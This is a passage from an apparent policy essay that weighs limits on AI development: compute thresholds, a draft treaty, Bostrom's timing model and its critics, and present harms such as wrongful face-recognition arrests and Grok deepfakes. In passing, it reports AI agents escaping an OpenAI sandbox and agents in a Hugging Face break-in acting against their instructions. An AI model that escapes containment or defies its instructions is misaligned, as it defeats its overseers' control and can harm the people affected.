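| 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 days |

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes *F* operations today will slip under a threshold *T* after

ln(*F*/*T*) / ln *g* years.

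For the treaty's ban at 10^24, that is about two years and seven months. It would be just over four years with a threefold gain and 14 months with a fiftyfold gain. The small cluster might not have enough memory for the largest models, so the last rows of the table may be too pessimistic.

The threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's AI safety law is already much less effective. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that. His Anthropic colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, even though it expects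 the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest could still have taken more than 10^26. The treaty's ban also starts a hundred times below that figure. But backslashN is partly right, because if frontier models take less computation than outsiders thought, every date in the example above comes sooner.

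To offset a sixfold gain each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to two after one year, and after two years a single H100 would exceed it.

That is why the treaty restricts research too. If Scher is right that research effort would fall to at most 10%, and progress slowed in proportion, the yearly gain would drop from 6 to 6^0.1, or about 1.2. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then need about 26 years to fall below the threshold, instead of less than three. But nobody knows whether progress would slow in proportion, because a few excellent researchers might achieve far more than their share.

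New algorithms might also help small secret teams less, because many help only in very large training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Ho and his co-authors assumed the same gain at every scale because they didn't have enough data to check. If Davidson is right, the cluster of 16 chips would improve more slowly than the table suggests.

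In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, with auditors checking how companies divide it. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This cap would be harder to get around with better algorithms than a limit on the size of training runs, because it also covers the experiments needed to find those algorithms.

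Someone would still have to decide which work the limits cover. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the safest definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety research, but when in doubt they would include too much rather than too little.

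Another option is to set a minimum pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss even if the computation stays the same, so this limit wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve, as a compute threshold does. But Kaplan notes that it ignores the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that companies could also game the limit. In its example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so its loss might stay above the minimum despite its abilities.

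### Secret projects

Governments can find the largest data centres fairly easily, since a site with 100,000 H100 chips has an enormous building and power supply. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably track sites with 10,000 chips too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

One proposal is to combine several methods of detection. A government that hid a cluster from satellites would also have to hide the purchase of the chips and keep the staff quiet. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that insiders can expose a secret project, but that this can take years. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments grasped its size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. If a secret AI project needed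 only two or three years, a defector might come forward too late to stop it.

Secret projects are a much bigger problem if the treaty comes late. In 2025, a secret project needed a huge computing cluster to match the most advanced AI systems, and governments can find clusters that large.

### Countries that don't sign

Scher and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. A treaty between only those two countries would therefore give researchers some time, but probably not the decades that Scher and his co-authors think alignment research may take.

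They reply that outsiders couldn't easily get chips, because members would sell AI chips and chipmaking machines only to one another. This would also give other countries a good reason to join. The restriction should work against most countries, since hardly any could build their own chip industry, but it would work less well against a country that already had a large stock of chips.

The threat of military strikes is less convincing. Scher and his co-authors cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Governments would be far more reluctant to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country such as Russia. If either America or China broke the treaty, the other would face the same problem.

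### What happens when a pause ends?

A pause could also lead to a dangerous rush afterwards. Suppose governments banned large training runs for two years but let everything else continue. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would be 36 times more efficient by the end. If companies had also quadrupled their stock of chips, their first new run could be equivalent to one 144 times larger than the last run before the pause. Progress that might have come in several steps would come in one, with less chance to learn along the way.

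This is a strong objection to a ban on training alone. The treaty tries to avoid the problem by also restricting research on algorithms and chips, and its council could limit how many chips factories make each year. At the end, one monitored project would go first, so companies wouldn't all be racing.

The proposal is weaker on what to do if the agreement suddenly collapsed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but it's hard to see who would make America or China do that. Scher and his co-authors mention kill switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips. They also considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

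### What earlier limits achieved

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating a new germ by accident. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

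Britain's Medical Research Council had supported a six-month moratorium of its own. The biologists' pause gave people time to study the danger and draw up safeguards. Donald Michie, who founded Edinburgh's machine intelligence research, thought his field might one day need a similar pause, but only if it raised legitimate concerns of the same kind. In that case, he wrote in a passage published in 1982, "I would certainly support such a 'holding operation'".

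The biologists had advantages over anyone trying to pause AI today. There were few of them, governments paid for most of their work, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. America's National Institutes of Health could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Scientists could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and they relaxed the rules as the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared. AI companies don't need government grants, and they already have billions of dollars at stake. Their closest equivalent to weakened bacteria is the sandbox, which is meant to contain AI agents, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

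Bans on human cloning look more successful, but there was little demand for it. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a baby. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed embryos. Few parents would accept those odds, and most people who need help having a child can use safer methods. Demand for strong AI would be much wider, and could include governments that want it for their armies.

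The closest precedent for the draft AI treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. The treaty has succeeded partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons could also get help with nuclear power. The draft AI treaty copies this bargain by letting members own and buy AI chips.

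But a thief could copy a finished AI model onto a hard drive, which is impossible with uranium. The nuclear treaty also let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons and asked all others not to acquire them. The AI treaty would instead demand the most from America and China, which have the most to lose from stopping.

The nuclear treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and tested its first bomb in 2006, and sanctions haven't made it give up its weapons. The world has so far survived having nine nuclear powers. Scher and his co-authors don't think it would survive one uncontrolled superintelligence, so by their standard an AI treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would fail. For people who mainly want a few more years to prepare, such a treaty could be well worth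 signing.

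## What would limits cost?

Even a treaty that delayed superintelligence by only a few years would have drawbacks. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could have saved many of them, their deaths would be among the harms of not having built it. Limits could also restrict what scientists may study, give a government or a few companies too much power, and let less careful countries take the lead.

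### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom did a great deal to make people take extinction from AI seriously. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease might die during surgery, but without it he has only months to live. Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position, because old age will kill us if nothing else does.

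His simplest test asks whether launching superintelligence now would give the average person more years of life than never launching it. Let *L*₀ be the years she has left without it, *L*₁ the years she has left if the launch goes well, and *p* the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching gives her *L*₁ years with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, so it lengthens her expected life if

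(1 − *p*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀

or, rearranged, if

*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age. For *L*₁, he supposes that new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

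If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still far above the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey.

### When does a year's delay pay for itself?

Most supporters of limits want to delay superintelligence, not to rule it out forever. Waiting helps if safety research makes the launch less dangerous, but some people will die before it happens. In Bostrom's model the average person has a 1-in-40 chance, or 2.5%, of dying in any given year. Dying early only costs her the long life if the launch would have succeeded, so a year's delay pays for itself roughly when

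fall in *p* during the year > 2.5% × (1 − *p*).

Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 18% after one year. That fall of 2 percentage points equals 2.5% of 80%, so the delay just about breaks even. The table shows how the result changes with the starting risk.

| Risk if launched now | Expected years of life, launching now | Expected years of life, waiting a year | Best wait |
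|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,305 | None |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,121 | 8 months |
| 50% | 700 | 752 | 9.4 years |

The exact rule is to keep waiting as long as

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to 19%. At 50% a year, they should wait until it falls to 3.4%. At only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting lowers the risk so little. The waits are longest when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful.

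The model overstates the harm of a short delay, though, because Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, when most people who die are old. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real death rate of about 0.76%, and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a one-year delay would do more good than harm whenever the risk was above about 6%, instead of 19%. Longer delays would do more harm per year, because people would grow older and more likely to die.

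### What the fuller models change

Bostrom then considers that people may care less about years in the distant future, that life after superintelligence may be better, and that a person's thousandth year may be worth less to her than her fiftieth. The next table adds these complications one at a time, with research still cutting the risk by 10% a year.

| Model | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
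|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each future year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life is also twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are also worth less the more a person has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even after the waits in the last row, the chance of killing everyone would be about 18% in one case and 21% in the other.

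In a further model, the speed of safety research varies. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately, and the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. If developers can also choose how fast they get to AGI, it is often best to hurry there and then pause before launching, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20%, the best launch date in the model is 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

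If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the paper therefore supports slowing down now. The 1.3-year pause is much longer than the 60 to 90 days Dario Amodei recommends.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a reason not to save the whole pause for the end. Its model allows for Bostrom's point that stronger systems can make safety research more productive, and for early lessons going out of date as AI changes. In one version, half of what researchers know still applies after each unit of progress. But waiting for better lessons leaves people unprotected, and a pause after AGI can't prevent another Hugging Face break-in before AGI arrives.

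Bostrom also models developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. Launching when the tests look good and waiting when they don't works better than any fixed date. Testing lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others. This favours a licence that depends on test results over a fixed-length moratorium, if the tests are reliable and somebody acts on them.

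### Whose lives count, and how long are they?

Olle Häggström says the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper counts only people who are alive today. A delay shortens their lives, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

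Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the view that only existing people matter deserves some weight, and he wanted to see what follows from it, but he doesn't hold it all things considered. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but Häggström suspects that it also lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that his paper encourages. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper without its qualifications.

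Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the results a lot. One forum reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. These people could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He guesses that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, wouldn't say 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom accepts that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left.

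The results also depend heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom told the forum that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that even a high risk can be compatible with a longer expected life. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait at a 20% risk would be nearly 11 years, not 8 months. A 20% risk would still pass the simple test, since the break-even would be 33%, but passing only means that launching now is better than never launching.

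The simple test also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only one person in a hundred did, the other 99 would be risking their lives to extend that person's. The average remaining life would be about 54 years, and the break-even risk would drop from 97% to 25%.

### Can a patient's choice stand in for everyone's?

Nobody could opt out of a superintelligence the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a lifting bridge with a passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives in the back. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. Any sane passenger would say no, and this one can because the driver asks first.

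The taxi story shows that the person who wants to take a risk shouldn't be the only one who decides. It doesn't show that a 1% risk is always too high, because the passengers have far less to gain than Bostrom's patient. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom answers that working out the odds can help whoever decides, as it helps a patient, but doesn't settle who should decide. He is right, but that means his paper can't justify a company launching without asking.

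Surgery also kills patients one at a time, and their families survive them. The forum reader who reran the basic model imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find this deal monstrous, but the simple test treats it the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. The extinction gamble is arguably worse, because it might leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that the test was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable.

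### Could narrow AI find the cures?

Much of the medical benefit might not need superintelligence. AlphaFold, a narrow Google DeepMind system that can't plan, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which helps scientists look for drugs. The futurist David Wood argues that AI without the most dangerous features could deliver the economic and humanitarian benefits that leaders hope for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep AI drug discovery legal for the same reason.

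Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify waiting longer. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before anyone launched a superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

But a cure for ageing may be too hard for narrow tools, and Bostrom points out that new treatments need years of clinical trials before they can lower death rates worldwide. Trials could also delay a superintelligence's cures, but in his simple test a 20-year delay would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to 95%, because the potential gain of 1,400 years is so large.

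How much a limit would harm patients depends heavily on what it covers. A ban on superintelligence that left narrow medical AI alone would deprive them only of the cures that narrow AI couldn't find in time. They would lose more under a ban on better algorithms, which would also slow down the narrow systems.

### Freedom of inquiry

Defenders of free research usually argue that scientists have a right to think and publish without asking permission, and that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will prove useful. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research "shall be free of constraint".

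Scientists already accept many constraints on their methods. A psychologist needs approval to experiment on people, and a physicist can't buy plutonium for experiments at home. A cap on huge training runs would be a similar constraint. It would apply to an industrial process that very few researchers could ever afford, and researchers would still be free to write about it.

A ban on publishing algorithms is much harder to defend, because it restricts ideas. The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when its export rules treated encryption software as a munition. The government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. The government greatly relaxed the rules in 2000, before the higher courts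 had settled the question. Officials were right that America's enemies could use encryption, but it now also protects almost every online payment.

Supporters of a ban can answer that no cipher could kill everyone. American courts have sometimes allowed censorship when the danger seemed great. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on dangerous algorithms might survive in court but fail to keep them secret.

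Limits could also deter research that nobody meant to forbid. A doctoral student who wasn't sure whether her project would make AI training cheaper might drop it, especially if a mistake could send her to prison. Some of the abandoned projects would be attempts to make AI safer.

### Who would hold the power?

Anyone with the authority to stop others from building powerful AI already has a great deal of power. Bostrom warns that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. If a pause exempted national security, the work might move to the military, where there is less public scrutiny and AI could help someone stage a coup.

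| Who pauses | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, voluntarily | Needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a rival catches up | Its lead may last only a few months |
| One government | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, military exemptions and abuse of power |
| Many governments, by treaty | Can cover military projects too | Could become permanent, with oppressive global enforcement |

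Bostrom finds the voluntary pause relatively attractive. But it's also the shortest, and it depends on the leading company being careful.

A temporary pause can easily become permanent. Since 1976 California has barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approves a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste, which it still had not done in 2025. A ban on superintelligence that could be lifted only with scientific consensus could last as long. A law could instead expire after, for example, three years unless legislators renewed it, so supporters would have to keep making their case.

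Licences also risk regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own benefit. A $5 million safety review would be a negligible expense for Google, but it could put a company the size of Pennine AI out of business. If established companies helped write the requirements, they could make them just expensive enough to keep newcomers out.

Unrestricted development concentrates power too. Very few companies can afford to train frontier models, even when no licence is required. One forum reader objected that Bostrom leaves out a future in which superintelligence obeys its owners perfectly and they use it to rule everyone else forever. If that is a serious possibility, a limit on superintelligence could prevent a far worse concentration of power than the limit itself creates.

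The drawbacks depend on the type of limit. Licences let a few approved companies sell something that nobody else may make. A ban for everyone gives no company that privilege, but it gives the police more to look for. A law could allow inspections of large data centres, which are much less intrusive than reading researchers' messages, and require a judge's warrant for any other search. That compromise will be harder to keep if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on a few chips.

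### What if rivals don't stop?

Politicians are probably most persuaded by the objection that other countries would carry on. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that a Western ban would hand China a monopoly on superintelligence and might leave rogue states and criminals to build their own in secret. It holds that only a good superintelligence could really protect people from a bad one. Its author would oppose a ban even without this risk, because he believes it is humanity's cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children".

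This argument is least convincing when applied to criminals, because a gang that wanted to train a frontier model would need a huge data centre and would find it much easier to steal a model from a company that already had one. China is a serious rival, and an American pause without a treaty could use up America's lead within months. But a good superintelligence can protect people only if its makers know how to control it, and if they don't, whoever wins the race will be the first to lose control.

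That gives each government a selfish reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states and finds that above a certain level of risk, pausing is a state's best choice. The threshold depends partly on how far ahead one state is. The paper puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% and calls this an evidence-based estimate, but the surveys it cites cover different outcomes and don't yield that number. In practice, governments' decisions depend on how large they believe the risk to be.

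Whether a country should race also depends on how much risk it would add by doing so. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's dominance would be one-tenth as bad as a catastrophe that killed everyone, and that joining the race would make that dominance 50 percentage points less likely. By its own standards, it should join only if doing so adds less than 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Joining may add very little risk if the rival will build superintelligence regardless, but it could add nearly all of the risk if the rival would hold back as long as the country did.

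The rivalry argument is therefore much stronger against a ban in one country than against an agreement. Legislators who worry about China could pass a ban that takes effect only when China adopts the same one, though that might take a long time. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996 and can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. An AI agreement that started with just America and China would need only those two to ratify it.

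## Why might the harms of current systems come first?

People who want present harms to come first point to cases like that of Angela Lipps, who spent more than five months in jail after police trusted a face-recognition match. A ban on superintelligence, even one that China joined, would not have helped her. In some of these cases officials believed a computer system that was wrong, while in others the system did roughly what someone asked.

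### When officials trust the machine

In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating bank fraud. Police in West Fargo, a separate city with a similar case, used face-recognition software on suspects' fake IDs, and it pointed to Lipps, who lives in Tennessee. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also checked the surveillance photographs. Fargo's police chief later said that the face on a fake ID might not belong to the person carrying it, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). So the software may have matched the photograph on the ID correctly.

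Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that her public defender used her bank records to get the charges dropped, and that she left jail on Christmas Eve. The police chief has admitted the errors. Her claims that police violated her civil rights and prosecuted her maliciously are still allegations, made in a lawsuit she filed in September 2026, as Ratanpal reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

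Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), hurt far more people, though less severely. Between August and October 2025 it opened 23,794 enquiries into parents who were claiming child benefit but seemed, from Home Office travel records, to have moved abroad. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that the records included flights people had booked but never taken. HMRC stopped payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts*. HMRC also saved £60 million.

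These figures come from official auditors, and HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), has welcomed their findings. But the auditors describe the scheme as data matching, so this is a failure of automation and not clearly of AI. AI may be next, since the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

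The same kind of trust can kill people in war. An American strike in 2026 killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) blames the strike partly on the military's faith in Maven, an AI tool from Palantir. Staff reportedly fed intelligence into Maven, which cut the work of choosing targets from hours to a few minutes, and assumed it would catch any errors. The deaths are undisputed, but the evidence for Maven's role comes from press reports. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system used in Gaza, called Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists.

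### When the system does as it's told

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress them. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The sample couldn't show how many of the people were real or had consented. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI that January. She alleges that Grok made sexual images of her, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14.

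The harm is harder to trace when the victim is the person using the chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company has also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of the 800 million it had then, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms them, but even a small effect either way would matter a great deal.

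Criminals have started to use AI agents too. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. A 2026 attack on the DWP locked benefit claimants out of its online services for at least four days. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, but investigators hadn't yet named a culprit, so AI's role is unproved. People are the suspected culprits in both cases, whereas in the Hugging Face break-in the agents acted against their instructions.

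Data centres can harm people who never use AI. To power one in Memphis, xAI brought in dozens of gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood already surrounded by heavy industry. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images that showed 33 turbines running, though none had an air permit. The company said the turbines were temporary and didn't need a permit. The county approved 15 in July. Residents say the turbines have made their air worse, but nobody has proved that they made a particular person ill.

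### Five reasons to start with these harms

Critics of the AI industry give several reasons why cases like these should come before the dangers of strong AI:

1. The harm is certain. Marcetic argues in Jacobin that AI is already doing immense harm because people are forcing an error-ridden technology into nearly every part of life.
2. The victims have names. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google fired her, answered the 2023 pause letter together with three co-authors. They accused it of ignoring the actual harm that people and companies were doing with automated systems.
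3. The remedies are known. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, Gebru says that developers should build a specific tool for a specific job, as other engineers do.
4. Existing law can reach those responsible. AI Now and two other groups published a plan for governing AI in 2023, and its first principle was to enforce existing laws vigorously.
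5. The burden falls on people with little power. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who runs the messaging app Signal, said in 2023 that present harms fall hardest on groups such as Black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers. She was stunned that Geoffrey Hinton didn't count those harms as existential.

Marcetic doesn't want people to ignore superintelligence. A week before his article, the same magazine published *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), in which Leigh Phillips urges the left to take the larger dangers seriously. The reasons in this section are therefore best read as an argument about what to do first.

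### A certain harm can still be the smaller one

Marcetic's lead example is a near miss rather than a certain harm. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot invented parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes had taken off to support a raid on the ship when officials checked the report and called off the raid. Nobody was hurt. Marcetic includes the incident because a war between America and China could have gone nuclear. That is a good reason, but people who worry about superintelligence also take a possible disaster seriously because it would be enormous.

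Priorities should depend on how much good an extra pound or hour would do. Suppose a grant would certainly spare 1,000 families a wrongful benefit suspension. The same money spent on AI safety would save eight lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, since there are about 8 billion people, but less than a hundredth of a life if it cut the chance by one in a trillion. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. The certainty of present harm is an advantage here, because a charity can check whether it helped the families and change course if it didn't.

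We can name some victims of current systems, but that is a weaker reason to put present harms first. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia, but only $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Having a name didn't make Rokia more deserving. Rules on face recognition also mostly benefit people we can't yet name, because police haven't yet arrested them by mistake. But known victims can sue, testify and explain what would have helped.

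### Remedies that nobody used

Police departments have known for years that they can avoid most wrongful arrests from face recognition by treating a match as a lead and looking for other evidence before they arrest anyone. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that officers in Jacksonville, Florida, treated matches as grounds for arrest. A written rule may not prevent this. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and he says the department's policy already limited matches to leads.

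HMRC had a warning too. In its pilot, 54% of the matches it investigated turned out to be ineligible claimants, but this fell to 38% in the full rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). A summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) notes that HMRC has since added employment checks at the start of the process. These failures support the case for priority, because a little money and management attention could prevent a lot of harm without a scientific breakthrough.

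Gebru's remedy, which is for small organisations to pool their data and tools, is less well tested. Her main example of the problem is Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that doctors use to transcribe notes on patients. Allison Koenecke of Cornell and her colleagues found in 2024 that it made up phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tried. Gebru blames the industry's habit of building one giant model for everything. One small organisation she admires, Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, gathers speech data to help revive the Māori language. She also estimates that a computing cluster her institute could buy once for $400,000 would replace almost $2 million a year of rented computing.

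But a narrow purpose doesn't make a tool safe. Face recognition software has a very specific task, and it still led police to Lipps. Gebru herself counts it among the bad parts of her field. Nobody yet knows how to prevent suicides linked to chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but no trial has shown that they save lives.

### How far the law reaches

Osorio's case is the best recent evidence that existing law can deal with AI. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank, and he sued the detective. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, applying a constitutional rule far older than computers. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the US constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion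 by AI". He also found that the detective did not have qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from being sued. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge hasn't ruled that he is liable.

But it took two years to get that far, and other victims have fewer legal options. The DWP's claimants can't sue hackers nobody has identified. The families of the Iranian schoolgirls have almost no chance in an American court, because the government is largely immune from claims over combat. Congress decided that existing law wasn't enough for sexual deepfakes. In May 2025 it made publishing them without consent a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request.

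The argument about power makes a better case for fairness than for putting present harms first. The people of Boxtown got the turbines while most of the benefits went elsewhere, so a government that cares about fairness has a reason to help them first. But people with little power would also suffer in a disaster caused by strong AI, and they have even less say over whether companies build it. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru told the podcaster Gil Duran that billionaires dwell on the end of the world because "they're so privileged they can't think of anything else". She may be right about billionaires, but their motives aren't evidence of how dangerous strong AI is.

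### Some present harms will grow

Marcetic writes as if AI hurts people only because it doesn't work well enough. Better models may fix some of the harms, but they will make others worse.

| Harm | What better models would probably do |
|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests | Make fewer errors per search, though police may search more and check less |
| Wrongful benefit decisions | Help a little, but they can't make up for bad travel records |
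| Military mistakes | Make fewer errors per target, but let commanders choose more targets |
| Sexual deepfakes | Make them more convincing and easier to produce |
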